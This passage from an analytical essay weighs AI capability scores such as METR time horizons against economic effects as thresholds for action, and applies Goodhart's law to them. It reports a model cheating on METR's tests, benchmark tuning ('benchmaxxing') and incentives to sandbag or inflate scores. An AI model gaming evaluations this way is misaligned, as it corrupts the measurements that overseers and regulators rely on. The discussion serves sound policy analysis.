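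The choice of success rate also affects how fast AI seems to improve. Naam argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predict. The table's figures for 80 percent success support this, since that horizon rose by only 30 percent in seven months. But the 50 percent horizon rose 2.6-fold, which is a doubling every five months (own calculation) and close to recent estimates of about four months for METR's horizon.

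The 80 percent figures are also sensitive to small changes in the data, because 80 percent is far outside the range of the two success rates. If agents had completed 30 percent of the longest tasks in October instead of 35 percent, the curve would have been steeper and the estimated 80 percent horizon 36 minutes (own calculation). The comparison is good evidence that horizons inferred from an index overstate what agents finish reliably at work. It does not establish how large the overstatement is or show that progress has slowed.

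Naam's comparison also omits Anthropic, which has not published comparable data. He says Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence from its report on the company. If Anthropic is well ahead of its rivals, their figures understate what the most advanced AI can do.

### When effects come too late

The best argument for capability scores is that AI's effects take time. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) says people should treat AI as a normal technology unless a discontinuity occurs, for example through recursive self-improvement. He predicted in an interview with Yascha Mounk that AI would transform society over decades rather than months. In his introduction to the talk, published under the same title by AI as Normal Technology, he adds that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

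If he is right, economic statistics could lag behind AI's abilities by decades. A capability score would give earlier warning, and so would internal data from AI companies. METR's estimate for Anthropic would mean a large change in the pace of AI development, but one company's research is too small a part of the economy for its speed to noticeably affect national output.

Some dangers do not depend on adoption. A hospital must buy, test and approve an AI diagnostic tool before benefiting from it, but it can be the target of an AI-assisted cyberattack without adopting any AI. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that GPT-6 Astra might have critical cyber capabilities and restricted it to more secure research environments. It would have made no sense to wait for an effect on productivity before doing so. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports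 that when OpenAI published its September figures, its chief scientist called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

A single threshold could mark both growth and danger only if the two reliably arrived together. Gemini 4 Argon is evidence that they don't. Google found no significant acceleration of AI research, but Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google, in its summary, could not rule out that the model had reached several danger thresholds. A combined threshold would either have missed the possible danger or indicated an acceleration that Google did not find.

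The consequences of error differ too. Suppose that, for someone defending against cyberattacks, an unnecessary precaution does 1 unit of harm and failing to take a necessary one does 99. The defender should take the precaution if the probability of danger is above 1 percent. An economist who considers it equally bad to announce a transformation wrongly and to miss one should announce it only if its probability is above 50 percent (own illustration). Even if both relied on the same capability score, they should act at different values of it.

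### When the threshold becomes a target

A published threshold can change the behaviour it is supposed to measure. This problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to break down when a government uses them for control. Suppose a company is 5 points short of a threshold that would bring it a large investment. If a month of real improvement adds 1 point and a month of tuning for the tests adds 5, the company can cross the threshold in one month by tuning instead of five by improving its system (own illustration). Once investment depends on the score, a given score is weaker evidence of real improvement.

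In 2015, American regulators accused Volkswagen of installing software in diesel cars that detected emissions tests and fully activated the pollution controls only during them. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen later pleaded guilty to criminal charges. The test measured emissions correctly under test conditions, but its results no longer showed how much the cars emitted on the road.

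This kind of tuning already happens with AI benchmarks, even without a legal threshold. iDNES.cz's *Gemini 4 míří k uživatelům. Uvnitř Googlu ale budí pochybnosti a rozpaky*, relaying a Bloomberg report, says that some Google employees doubted whether Gemini 4 Argon's test results matched its practical performance, especially in programming. It connects the model with "benchmaxxing", which means tuning a model to score as high as possible on standard tests. Doubts among unnamed employees don't prove that Google did this.

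A model can also exploit a test without any instruction from the company. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated those attempts. If a legal duty had applied above a certain horizon, whether it covered the model could have depended on METR's rule on cheating.

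Companies can have reasons to lower a score as well as raise it when regulation or funding depends on it. If a law imposed costly duties on models with more than 170 index points, a company with a score of 172 would have a reason to withhold a strong benchmark result or test its model with weaker software. If an investor offered a bonus for reaching 170, a company at 168 would have a reason to inflate its score. Independent evaluators who choose the tests and keep them secret could limit both kinds of manipulation, but they would need access to the most capable version of the model.

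A threshold that applies to one model can also move work to other models. In the week after OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra, the computing power allocated to models of its class fell by 59.2 percent in the research OpenAI analyzed. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the decline. OpenAI interprets this as researchers finding other uses for the chips. The restriction worked as intended for one model, but it would have been a poor way to slow AI research as a whole.

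Targets based on effects can fail too if the effects are easy to count and easy to produce. A company rewarded for software releases could split one release into ten. National output over several years is much harder to manipulate, because companies would have to sell more goods and services to raise it.
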